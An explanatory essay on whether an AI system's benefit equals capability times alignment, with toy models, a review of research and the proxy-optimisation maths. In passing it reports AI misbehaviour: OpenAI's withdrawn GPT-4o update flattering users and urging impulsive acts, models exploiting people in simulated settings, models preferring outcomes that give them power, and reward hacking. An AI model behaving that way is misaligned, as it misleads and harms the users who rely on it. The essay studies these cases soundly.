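# Does an AI system's benefit equal its capability times its alignment?

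## What does it mean to say that benefit is capability times alignment?

AI researchers usually distinguish between a system's capability (how good it is at getting things done) and its alignment (whether the things it gets done are the ones people want). One simple proposal is that the good an AI system does equals its capability times its alignment. On this view, a highly capable system with the wrong aims is worth little, and so is a system with the right aims that can't do anything.

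The proposal is appealing mostly because it turns a vague worry into arithmetic. Whether the arithmetic is right depends on the definitions of benefit, capability and alignment, and even more on what a low alignment score means.

### Capability, alignment and benefit

Capability, or C, is how well a system can achieve the goals it pursues, whatever those goals are. A program that detects fraud and a program that commits it can be equally capable. Writers on AI safety use the word loosely, and *Change my mind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the complaint that no one knows what they mean by "highly capable". This is a problem because the concern about such systems rests on the assumptions that people will spend a lot of time and money to get them and that they can be more destructive than weaker ones. The post points to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who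 collected many definitions of intelligence and then proposed their own. Their definition, which is close to C, is roughly the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments.

Alignment, or A, is how closely what a system pursues matches what the relevant people want or value, on a scale from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. *Alignment and capabilities*, another forum post, illustrates the difference between alignment and capability with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. A thousand copies of GPT-4, each given some seed money, could not each found a company, do the market research, hire the staff and file the paperwork, because GPT-4 lacks the capability. Once a later system can do all this, what it is "trying" to do starts to matter a great deal.

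Poor alignment needn't involve malice. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about people who, perhaps inadvertently, give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". But "our own" leaves open whose objectives count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Debt-collection software may serve the lender perfectly without serving the borrower at all, so we can't assign a value to A until we name the principal, the person or group whose goals the system is supposed to serve.

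Benefit, or V, is the good a system does in the world minus the harm. Yudkowsky's 2016 glossary entry *'Beneficial'* reserves the word for whatever the speaker means by "really actually good", with no mistakes in the evaluation. This strict usage distinguishes an AI that does good from one that fools people into thinking it does. Benefit is also distinct from alignment. According to *AI Benefits Post 2*, an AI need not be well aligned to be beneficial, and only one of the several senses of "aligned" that the post considers would make an AI beneficial by definition. The formula needs this distinction because if someone defines alignment as the tendency to produce benefit, V = C × A is close to true by definition and therefore uninformative.

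A system can be very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Suppose a canteen uses software to schedule its kitchen and rates the software by a score that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Because kitchen time is limited, making one meal more pleasant leaves less time for others, and the highest achievable score may come from serving as many meals as possible and giving up on satisfaction entirely. A capable scheduler would find this extreme and score very well, while a clumsy one might never reach it. The two attributes and the optimum that sacrifices satisfaction come from a diagram in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a mathematical paper on how imperfect alignment can end in catastrophe.

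*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls dangers of this type "Harms from Misdirected Competence" and separates them from the dangers of systems that are simply bad at their tasks. If a canteen's software crashes at noon, the problem is incompetence, and better engineering will fix it. The same engineering would probably make lunch worse if it improved the meal-maximising scheduler. The paper notes a real dispute of this form, in which researchers who worry about AI takeover may object to a proposal precisely because it makes AI systems more competent.

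### The product, the signed product and the sum

The product model is the claim that

V = C × A

up to a constant that fixes the units. It has three immediate consequences.

Benefit is zero if either factor is zero, so a system with no alignment provides no benefit however capable it is, and neither does a perfectly aligned system with no capability.

Improving one factor increases benefit more when the other is high. Raising A by 0.1 increases benefit by 0.1 × C, which is 0.2 for a system with C = 2 and 1 for a system with C = 10. (In calculus notation, ∂V/∂A = C and ∂V/∂C = A.) So if the model holds, a given gain in alignment adds the most benefit in the most capable systems.

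If neither score can fall below zero, benefit can't either, so the formula implies that the worst an AI system can do is nothing. This should make a reader suspicious, because the subject exists because people think an AI system could do serious harm.

Adding the factors instead, V = C + A, changes the first two consequences. A gain of 0.1 in alignment is then worth 0.1 on any system, strong or weak, and a system with C = 10 and no alignment still scores 10. A sum also depends on the units in an ugly way. If somebody restates capability on a scale a hundred times finer, alignment all but drops out of the total, while under the product every system's benefit grows by the same factor and the ranking stays put. (The product has its own demands on the scales, in particular that zero really means none.)

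Four imaginary systems show the differences. Two are weak (C = 2) and two are strong (C = 10), and each pair has one well-aligned system (A = 0.9) and one badly aligned system (A = 0.2). The numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary. The table also includes the signed product model, which replaces A with a = 2A − 1. This factor runs from −1, for a system opposed to what people want, to +1, for a fully aligned one, so an A of 0.9 becomes 0.8 and an A of 0.2 becomes −0.6.

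| System (C, A) | Product, C × A | Signed product, C × (2A − 1) | Sum, C + A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| (10, 0.9) | 9 | 8 | 10.9 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.4 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| (10, 0.2) | 2 | −6 | 10.2 |

The models rank the strong, badly aligned system in the bottom row differently. Under the plain product, it is the second best of the four, slightly ahead of the weak, well-aligned system. Under the signed product, it is the worst by a wide margin, and under the sum, it is nearly level with the best. Raising C from 2 to 10 at A = 0.2 increases benefit by 1.6 under the product and reduces it by 4.8 under the signed product, so whether the upgrade is desirable depends on what an alignment of 0.2 means.

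The plain product also fails to distinguish a powerful scheduler that ruins lunch from a weaker one that is perfectly aligned. The first, with C = 10 and A = 0.2, scores 2, and so does the second, with C = 2 and A = 1.

The signed product also depends on an assumption about where the harmless midpoint lies. Setting a = 2A − 1 puts it at A = 0.5, but it could be elsewhere. If it were at 0.2, both badly aligned systems would score zero.

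### What a score of 0.2 could mean

Most of the confusion around the formula comes from A, because people run together at least four different quantities under the one letter.

On one reading, A is the probability that the system pursues the intended goal. Suppose A is 0.9. If the system does good of size C when it pursues that goal and has no effect otherwise, the expected benefit is 0.9 × C + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9 × C, which is the product model. If a failure instead does as much harm as a success does good, the expected benefit is 0.9 × C − 0.1 × C, or 0.8 × C, which is the signed product.

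Even "nine times in ten" is ambiguous. It could mean that a system goes wrong on a tenth of its tasks, or that there is a one-in-ten chance it has the wrong goal and goes wrong on all of them. The average failure rate is the same, but occasional failures are a nuisance that users can learn to catch, while in the second case a single chance outcome determines whether every task goes wrong.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) formalizes a similar reading, with harm in place of benefit. The paper considers a benchmark that measures ε, the proportion of the time a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tasks. If more capable models can do more damage per misstep, the size of a harm might grow over time as r^t, where t is time and r is the growth factor. The expected harm is then H = ε × r^t. Suppose the misbehaviour rate halves every year while the damage per incident triples. The expected harm grows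 by half each year, even though the benchmark results steadily improve.

On a second reading, A is the fraction of human values that the system's objective captures, so 0.9 means it covers nine-tenths of what people care about. Benefit would equal capability times A only if each value contributed separately and the system left the missing tenth unserved without doing further damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives reason to doubt this. It models a human who gives an AI agent a proxy objective that omits part of what the human values, and it derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the resulting loss to be arbitrarily large. Where those conditions hold, covering nine-tenths of the values does not guarantee nine-tenths of the benefit. Covering every value may not be enough either. The canteen's score includes both values, but the customers still get a miserable lunch because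 the score trades one value against the other at the wrong rate, which a simple count of values doesn't measure.

A can also be defined as a signed factor from the start, without first using a 0-to-1 score. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) models an agent's decisions as a Markov decision process, a standard set-up in which the agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. It defines the degree of alignment between a norm, meaning a rule the agent follows, and a human value by how the norm changes preferences over those moves. The change can be for better or worse, so this definition allows negative scores, which would go to norms that work against the value. Each score covers a single norm and a single value, so it doesn't by itself measure the alignment of a whole AI system.

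The fourth reading is geometric, and it's the one on which the product looks most natural. One arrow represents the direction in which people want the world to move, and a second arrow, of length C, represents the system's effect. The part of that effect that goes in the direction people want is C × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. At 0 degrees all of the effect helps people, at 90 degrees it neither helps nor harms them, and at 180 degrees all of it works against them. The signed factors in the table correspond to angles of about 37 degrees (for 0.8) and 127 degrees (for −0.6).

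*Utility Engineering* (2025) computes something very like this cosine. It estimates how much language models prefer some outcomes to others, takes another set of scores for the same outcomes, and reports the correlation between the two lists as "alignment". A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers once each has had its average subtracted. In one experiment, the other scores recorded how much personal power an outcome would give the AI. In another, they recorded how far an outcome would help the AI replicate, and some models reached an alignment with these scores, called "fitness alignment", of over 50%. The method can measure agreement with any target, including undesirable ones like these, so it measures alignment with human values only if the user picks them as the target. A correlation also ignores length, so two models with identical preferences get the same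 score even if one has much more power to act on them. The paper gauges capability separately, by plotting alignment against accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that serves as a rough measure of it.

The benefit of the strong system with the score of 0.2 depends on which of these meanings the score has, so an argument that switches meanings partway through can reach nearly any conclusion. If the score is a cosine, 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees, and the system pushes mostly sideways and does a little good, +2 in all. If the score is a probability and failures are harmless, the benefit is also +2, but only on average. If failures are as bad as successes are good, the average is −6. If the score is the fraction of values captured, the benefit is undetermined, because the loss depends on what the system does to the other four-fifths.

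### Where the formula comes from

V = C × A seems to have no canonical paper and no obvious originator, and the explicit versions are informal.

One of them is a comment on an online forum, in a thread about whether AI is easy to control. The commenter wanted to recast the debate in terms of an alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to make a system aligned, and wrote utility as AI capability times "alignment loss". Taken literally, this would mean that a larger loss gives more utility, so the commenter presumably meant the share of capability that survives the loss. The commenter then compares the most powerful unrestricted AI with the most powerful restricted one, each times the resources behind it, and asks which side would prevail. This claim has little in common with the product model except that both use multiplication. Its second factor reflects how much capability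 is lost in making a system aligned, while the product model's second factor is how much of a system's capability goes toward what people want.

*Alignment Tax*, a web-based teaching simulation by Homo Deus Lab, calculates welfare as capability × (1 − risk), with risk rising as capability rises. It has no authority as research, but it suggests that formulas like this are in circulation.

The nearest formal relative is a training rule at OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company changed the way it teaches models to handle risky requests. Earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, and the result was brittle. Asked in neutral technical language for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, OpenAI's o3 model answered in full. When the same request came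 in slightly more suspicious wording, o3 refused. The new method grades the reply and pays less attention to guessing the user's intent. One reward model scores the reply's safety s from 0 to 1, by how well it keeps to the content policy. Another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and a reply can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by offering a useful and harmless alternative. The reward is

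r = h × s

A complete set of firing instructions might have h near 1, but it gets no reward because s = 0. A curt refusal is fully safe but gets little reward because h is low. The highest-scoring reply gives as much help as the policy permits. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the numbers and offered safety standards and a vendor checklist instead.

The rule resembles C × A, but helpfulness in one reply isn't capability, and keeping to a content policy is only a small part of alignment. Like C × A, the rule also has a floor at zero, so a reply that would help someone build a weapon and a reply of gibberish can both earn 0. That may be fine in training, where the reward only has to steer the model toward better replies, but it would fail as an account of benefit in the world. When judging the finished models, Yuan and colleagues kept the two scores separate instead of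 multiplying them. On a sample of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, they reported safety by itself and averaged helpfulness over the safe replies only.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a related but more elaborate formula. Its total utility is a weighted average of the user's performance and the AI's, scaled up or down by a probability term that depends on trust, so it combines a sum with something like a product. The model also has a parameter for "alignment strength". Under its assumptions of one user, one AI and an environment that drifts at a constant rate, raising that parameter always increases the total error. This doesn't refute the product model, because alignment strength and A are different quantities. Raising alignment strength leaves the long-run gap between user and AI unchanged, while the lag of both adds to the error.

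Long before the idea was applied to AI, defence analysts said that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament, where it reads "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". It has the same form as the product model, with hostile intent in place of alignment and danger in place of benefit. If either factor is zero, there is no threat. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended when the intent went away with the fall of the Soviet Union, not because anyone removed the capability. However, Singer's formula multiplies estimates to give a perceived threat, so a state can feel threatened by a neighbour that has no hostile plans.

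The signed version has a precedent in Japanese management philosophy. Kazuo Inamori, who founded the ceramics and electronics company Kyocera, held that the result of a person's life or work is attitude times effort times ability, and the company still publishes the formula in *The Result of Our Life or Work= Attitude×Effort×Ability*. Effort and ability run from 0 to 100, while attitude runs from −100 to +100. The company argues for multiplying because a person of average ability who works extremely hard can then outdo a genius who barely tries, but adding can give the same ranking. For example, 50 for ability and 100 for effort beats 100 and 10 either way. The negative range for attitude matters more, because it means that greater ability can make the result worse. With effort at 80 and attitude at −50, a person with an ability of 40 scores −160,000, and one with an ability of 80 scores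 −320,000.

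## Why multiply the two rather than add them?

The best argument for multiplying is that an AI system does good only if it both pursues what people want and succeeds. In probability theory, multiplication gives the chance that all the required conditions hold.

### A chain of conditions

Take the canteen's scheduling software again, and suppose a well-run lunch is worth 100 to the customers compared with the lunch they would get without the software. The software may be trying to produce that lunch, or it may be chasing something else, such as the number of meals served. Then

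expected benefit = value at stake × P(it pursues the intended goal) × P(it succeeds, given that it does)

If success is worth 100, and the software has a 0.9 chance of having the right goal and then a 0.6 chance of achieving it, the expected benefit is 100 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 54. This is the product model, with alignment as the first probability, capability as the second, and the value at stake as the constant.

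Adding the two gives impossible answers. The sum of 0.9 and 0.6 is 1.5, which isn't a probability. Their average is 0.75, which would put the software's benefit at 75, but even if the software certainly had the right goal, its benefit would be only 60. A sum makes sense when two things contribute separately, as when a canteen makes money from lunches and from a vending machine that works even if the kitchen is closed. Capability and alignment don't seem to contribute separately.

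The product also gives advice about where to spend effort. Raising alignment by 0.1 makes the expected benefit 100 × 1.0 × 0.6 = 60, a gain of 6. Raising capability by 0.1 makes it 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63, a gain of 9. The scarcer factor deserves the effort, provided that both improvements cost the same. (They probably don't. Going from 0.9 to certainty about a system's goals sounds a lot harder than going from 0.6 to 0.7 on success.)

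The derivation doesn't require the two probabilities to be independent, because the second is conditional on the first. But the advice works only if developers can change one without affecting the other. If the training that gives the software the right goal also makes it a worse planner, the gain will be less than 6. The second probability is also narrower than C, because it covers only the intended goal. A scheduler could be excellent at maximising the meal count but mediocre at making lunch pleasant, because pleasantness is harder to predict.

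The advice also assumes that a failure is worth zero rather than something negative. If software with the wrong goal succeeded just as often and did 100 of damage each time, the expected benefit would be 48, and the advice would reverse, because 0.1 more alignment would add 12 and 0.1 more capability would add only 8.

The chain can include more than two conditions. Somebody also has to use the system, and if the kitchen staff ignore the schedule half the time, 54 becomes 27. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the probability that the user relies on the AI depends partly on the AI's capability, and that probability weights a utility that depends on alignment. A user who doesn't rely on the AI acts on their own judgement, and the result needn't be zero. The model also allows what the paper calls "trust traps". Reliance also depends on how well the AI agrees with its user, so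 it can stay high while both drift away from the norms around them, and more use then causes more loss.

### InstructGPT and the training of helpful models

The chain makes a product plausible, but it doesn't show that real systems behave that way. The usual evidence is that alignment changes how much benefit a given amount of capability produces, and a well-known early example comes from OpenAI.

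OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to make the model do what users ask. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good replies and rank the models' replies from best to worst. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They called the resulting models InstructGPT and built them in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

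Raters preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models hadn't merely learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

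This fits the product model. If the small tuned model has C = 2 and A = 0.9, and the large untuned one has C = 10 and A = 0.1, the products are 1.8 and 1. But a sum fits too, as long as alignment gets enough weight. If each 0.1 of alignment counts for 2 points, the totals are 2 + 18 = 20 for the small model and 10 + 2 = 12 for the large one. Anyone can choose that weight after seeing the result, so a ranking of two systems can't show whether to multiply or add.

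Ouyang and colleagues compared several kinds of training at all three sizes, but this doesn't settle whether to multiply or add, because they measured the outcome as a win rate against a fixed opponent. Win rates can't go above 100%, so an equal improvement in quality can look smaller in a model that already wins most of the time.

The training also changed more than alignment. Ouyang and colleagues count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and being helpful takes skill. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes a conception on which alignment is the reliable execution of tasks, which would leave no separate factors to multiply. The training made the models worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the researchers mixed some of the original training material back in.

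A rater's preference also isn't the same as benefit. The raters weren't the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers wanted. Early in the project, they also marked whether each reply was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply.

People still disagree about how hard it is to separate the two factors. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, argues that alignment work can make systems more capable, mainly citing RLHF, because GPT-4 is far more useful than the raw model it was built on. One commenter replies that RLHF rewards whatever people happen to prefer, which mixes ethics with usefulness, and that a company could get the usefulness by telling raters to ignore harmlessness. The post also quotes Anthropic, another AI developer,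 reporting in 2022 that its alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced some abilities of models under about 10 billion parameters. Larger models gained more from alignment training, as we would expect if the factors multiply, but the gain was in capability, while the product model is about benefit.

Other measurements across model sizes give mixed results. In the same Anthropic research, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reward rose along roughly parallel curves for models of different sizes, as we would expect on that scale if capability and alignment add. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that the average improvement from RLHF shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the model grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, with the same reward model throughout. If the two multiply, we would expect the improvement to grow. *Scaling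 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that larger models gain less from the same reward model because they start with higher scores. These results measure rewards and test scores rather than benefit, so they are only weak evidence against multiplying.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A second case comes from ordinary use. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to roll it back within days. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

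OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement, including better use of the model's memory of its users, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April, and OpenAI began a full rollback on the 28th. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

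Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the model based on the users' response.

The model apparently kept its abilities, but its aims shifted toward pleasing people, and it became worse to have around. The product formula explains this as the same capability with lower alignment, but a sum, or any other formula in which benefit rises with alignment, explains it equally well. To tell a product from a sum, OpenAI would have had to make the same change to a much weaker model and see whether it lost less benefit, as the product predicts. OpenAI also changed several things at once and never measured benefit before and after, so the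 episode is a poor experiment, though still useful as a case history.

A better experiment would need to measure benefit by something other than users' approval. OpenAI relied on whether users liked the model when it launched the update, and by that measure the update was an improvement. A study using the same measure would have recorded a gain in benefit when there was a loss, so it could not have reliably shown whether capability and alignment multiply or add.

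### What would separate a product from a sum

The natural test is a two-by-two experiment. Researchers would build a weak and a strong system, each in a well-aligned and a badly aligned version, and measure how much good each of the four does. They would then look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of alignment depends on the level of capability. The four test systems show what each model predicts when alignment rises from 0.2 to 0.9:

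| Model | Gain at C = 2 | Gain at C = 10 | Interaction (difference between the gains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.4 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Signed product | 2.8 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Sum | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

An interaction would rule out a plain sum but wouldn't establish the product, because many other formulas also have interactions. The product is a stricter claim, since it requires the well-aligned version to be worth 4.5 times as much as the badly aligned one at both levels of capability. Even this depends on the scale used to measure benefit, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum and removes the interaction.

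*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), for example, tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of four sizes on removing offensive words from a sentence. At the smallest size, GPT-3 got 1.0% right and InstructGPT 1.6%, a gain of 0.6 points. At the largest, GPT-3 got 38.5% and InstructGPT 35.6%, a loss of 2.9 points. The interaction, which is the second difference minus the first, is −3.5 points, whereas the product predicts a positive one. Combining the reported standard errors gives about 1.9 points, so this could easily be noise, and accuracy on one narrow task is a poor measure of benefit in the world.

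No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the full test on AI systems. Several have a suitable design but vary or measure the wrong things. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used a two-by-two design with 1,000 participants, but it varied whether the assistants were extroverted or introverted and affirmative or critical, not how capable they were. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied safety training to models of 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. With one version of the training, they scored 69.9 and 88.8 respectively on a test of how agents cope with malicious users, which is closer to a measure of alignment than of benefit.

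*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) gets closer. In the study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. One version supported the user's goal of correcting factual errors, another also supplied sources for its corrections, and a third helped with the errors but also simplified the text without being asked, which the user didn't want. The fourth didn't help with the facts, though it implied that it could fix spelling. The versions differed in both usefulness and agreement with the user's goal, but the study didn't vary the two independently, and it measured how cooperative the chatbot seemed. The GPT-4o episode suggests that we shouldn't rely on such perceptions.

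The best outcome measure is in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), where people played a card game with AI advice and each prediction was either right or wrong. "Alignment" here means the match between the AI's confidence in a prediction and the person's own. The researchers varied it by biasing which cards people saw. In the theory behind the experiment, a poor match limits how good the joint decisions can be, however rationally the person behaves. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that 703 people took part and that the groups with different degrees of alignment had the same AI model. The experiment therefore varies alignment, in a rather specialized sense, while keeping capability fixed, which covers half of the two-by-two comparison of capability and alignment.

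Plotting benefit against size for released models wouldn't separate the effects of capability and alignment, because behaviour also changes with size, by an unknown amount and not in a consistent direction. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained 11 models in settings that rewarded harmful behaviour. Larger models exploited people less in a simulated therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in one about advice on actions (+0.81). *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar split between two families of models. In one, the larger model was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe, while in the other, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed.

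A simple game might be the place to start, such as Coins, which *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses to study how people perceive the warmth and competence of their AI partners. Two players walk around a room and earn rewards by picking up coins, and the incentives let each player act selfishly or for the other's good. Researchers could vary how fast the agent collects coins and how much weight it gives its partner's reward, then record what the human partner actually earns. The results might not carry over to systems that give medical advice, but the two factors would be separate and the benefit would be countable.

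### Ability times motivation

Work psychologists have argued for decades about an almost identical formula, that a person's performance equals ability times motivation. Unlike the AI version, there are data on this one. Victor Vroom stated in 1964 that the two interact rather than add, other theorists followed, and the idea entered textbooks. The reasoning is the chain of conditions again, since even a clever employee achieves nothing without trying, and trying achieves nothing if the employee has no idea what to do.

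In *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability...*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that appeared to measure ability, motivation and performance properly. None had published the statistics needed to test for an interaction, so the team asked the original researchers for their data. They ended up with 55 samples (11,283 people) for the separate effects of ability and motivation, and 40 samples (8,507 people) for the interaction. Ability meant scores on objective cognitive tests. Motivation meant either a general tendency to work hard or the effort a person put into a particular task. Measures of performance included supervisors' ratings, sales, training results and simulated work.

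The method was to predict performance from ability and motivation as separate terms, then add their product and see how much the prediction improved. After corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of people in some samples, the correlation between predicted and actual performance rose from .56 to .58. Ability accounted for 60.1% of the variation that the full model explained, motivation for 30.5%, and their product for 9.4%.

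The team also checked whether ability matters more among motivated people, as it should if ability and motivation multiply. They found only a slight increase. Before any corrections, the slope of performance on ability was .22 at low motivation, .24 at average motivation and .25 at high motivation. Across 67 separate analyses, the slope rose with motivation by at least .10 in 23, fell by at least .10 in 17 and hardly changed in the other 27. Van Iddekinge and colleagues concluded that the effects are additive.

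The product could still be right, because over a narrow range it looks much like a sum. Suppose benefit really is C × A, but a study includes only systems with C between 9 and 10 and A between 0.85 and 0.95. Raising alignment across that range adds 0.90 to the weaker systems and 1.00 to the stronger ones, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. Workplace studies also cover a limited range, because people with no motivation at all tend not to have jobs. If the formula were exactly right, slopes of .22 and .25 would mean that the "highly motivated" group was only about 14% more motivated than the group with low motivation. That difference seems too small for limited range to be the full explanation, although no one has a scale for motivation with a true zero.

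The interaction made up 2.3% of the explained variation in laboratory studies and 17.0% in studies of performance on the job. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had expected it to be stronger in the laboratory, since experimenters can create a wider range of motivation than an office contains. The interaction was also larger in published work (12.2%) than in unpublished work (2.0%), and larger in small samples, as one would expect if some of it were a statistical fluke. The highest share, 27.6%, came from only five samples with 700 people in total.

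Vancouver and colleagues disputed the conclusion in 2021, arguing on conceptual grounds that ability and motivation should interact, and that regression is the wrong way to test whether they do. Van Iddekinge and colleagues defended both the method and the result in their reply, *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*. The estimate for ability, at least, doesn't look unusual. The 2018 analysis found an average correlation of .18 between ability and job performance before corrections. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) found .16 across 153 samples and 40,740 people.

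The analogy with employees is a reason not to rely on the chain-of-conditions argument alone for AI. The argument is just as persuasive about employees, yet the data on them mostly look like a sum. The analogy is a weaker guide to what an experiment on AI would find, because studies of motivation mostly measure how hard people work, while alignment is about what the work is for. A misaligned scheduler may do a great deal of work toward the wrong goal, whereas an unmotivated employee gets little done. Employers also screen out extreme cases, but AI developers can build them, including a system with enormous capability and almost no alignment. Capability could make up for that lack of alignment if the two were added, but not if they were multiplied. Workplace data can't show which formula fits such a system, because they include no comparable employees.

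## What happens when a capable system optimises a goal that is only partly right?

Most of the mathematical theory of partly wrong goals concerns proxy objectives, such as the canteen's score, which are measurable goals that a system optimises in place of what people value. In one simple model, the benefit of optimising a proxy is exactly the product of capability and alignment. In another, only slightly more complicated model, the benefit is a product at first but later becomes a loss, even though the system keeps pushing in the same direction.

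### Picking the best of many options

Suppose the canteen's software generates n possible schedules, scores each one with a proxy, and uses the schedule with the highest score. The true value of a schedule to the customers varies with standard deviation σ (a measure of the typical spread), and the proxy has a correlation of ρ with true value. Suppose also that score and value are jointly normal. This means that both follow bell curves and that, on average, value rises with score along a straight line. The expected gain over a schedule picked at random is then

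gain = ρ × σ × i(n)

where i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

The winning schedule's score is i(n) standard deviations above average. Because of the straight line, each standard deviation of score is worth ρ × σ of true value. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10, the gain is 7.7 for 10 schedules, 12.5 for 100 and 16.2 for 1,000.

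This is the product model, with ρ as alignment, i(n) as capability and σ as the constant. It also covers the signed version, since a negative ρ makes the gain negative. More capability can make up for poor alignment. A proxy with ρ = 0.5 needs a little over 200 schedules to match the gain of 13.8 that a proxy with ρ = 0.9 gets from 10.

However, the product holds only if capability is measured by i(n), which grows very slowly. For large n, i(n) is close to √(2 log n), a standard result that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses in its proofs. Anyone who measured capability by the number of schedules searched would see strongly diminishing returns.

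The winner's score also exaggerates its value. If the proxy is true value plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and true value means that the noise has three times the variance of the value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 schedules is then about 65 points above average on the proxy but only 16 points above average in true value. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In this model, the winner is worth less than its score suggests, but true value still rises as the search widens.

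*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that a similar result holds even when the error depends on the true value, provided that both are normally distributed and the value varies more than the error. If we consider only options above a certain score and keep raising that cutoff, the correlation between score and value among the remaining options shrinks toward zero, so the proxy barely helps to rank them by value. But their average value keeps growing. The paper calls this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

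### Going too far in a roughly right direction

The straight line is a strong assumption, because adding more of a good thing often stops helping. Suppose customers' ideal lunch has service 6 units faster and a meal 8 units more pleasant than the present one, which puts it 10 units away (6, 8 and 10 are the sides of a right-angled triangle). If value falls by the square of the distance from the ideal, the present lunch is 100 points below perfect.

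The software changes only the speed of service. Its direction has a cosine of 6/10, or 0.6, to the direction of the ideal, which is its alignment on the geometric reading. If it has enough capability to travel c units, the gain is

100 − [(6 − c)² + 8²] = 12c − c²

The first term is a product of capability and alignment (12 is 2 × 10 × 0.6). The second is the loss from overshooting, and it grows faster than the first.

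| Distance travelled, c | Product term, 12c | Actual gain, 12c − c² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 |
| 12 | 144 | 0 |
| 15 | 180 | −45 |

For small c, the product is nearly right. At c = 6, service is as fast as anybody wants, and the gain peaks at 36. Beyond that, staff rush people through lunch. At c = 12, the customers are no better off than at the start, and at c = 15 they are 45 points worse off. Alignment is 0.6 throughout, so the increase in capability alone turns the benefit into a loss.

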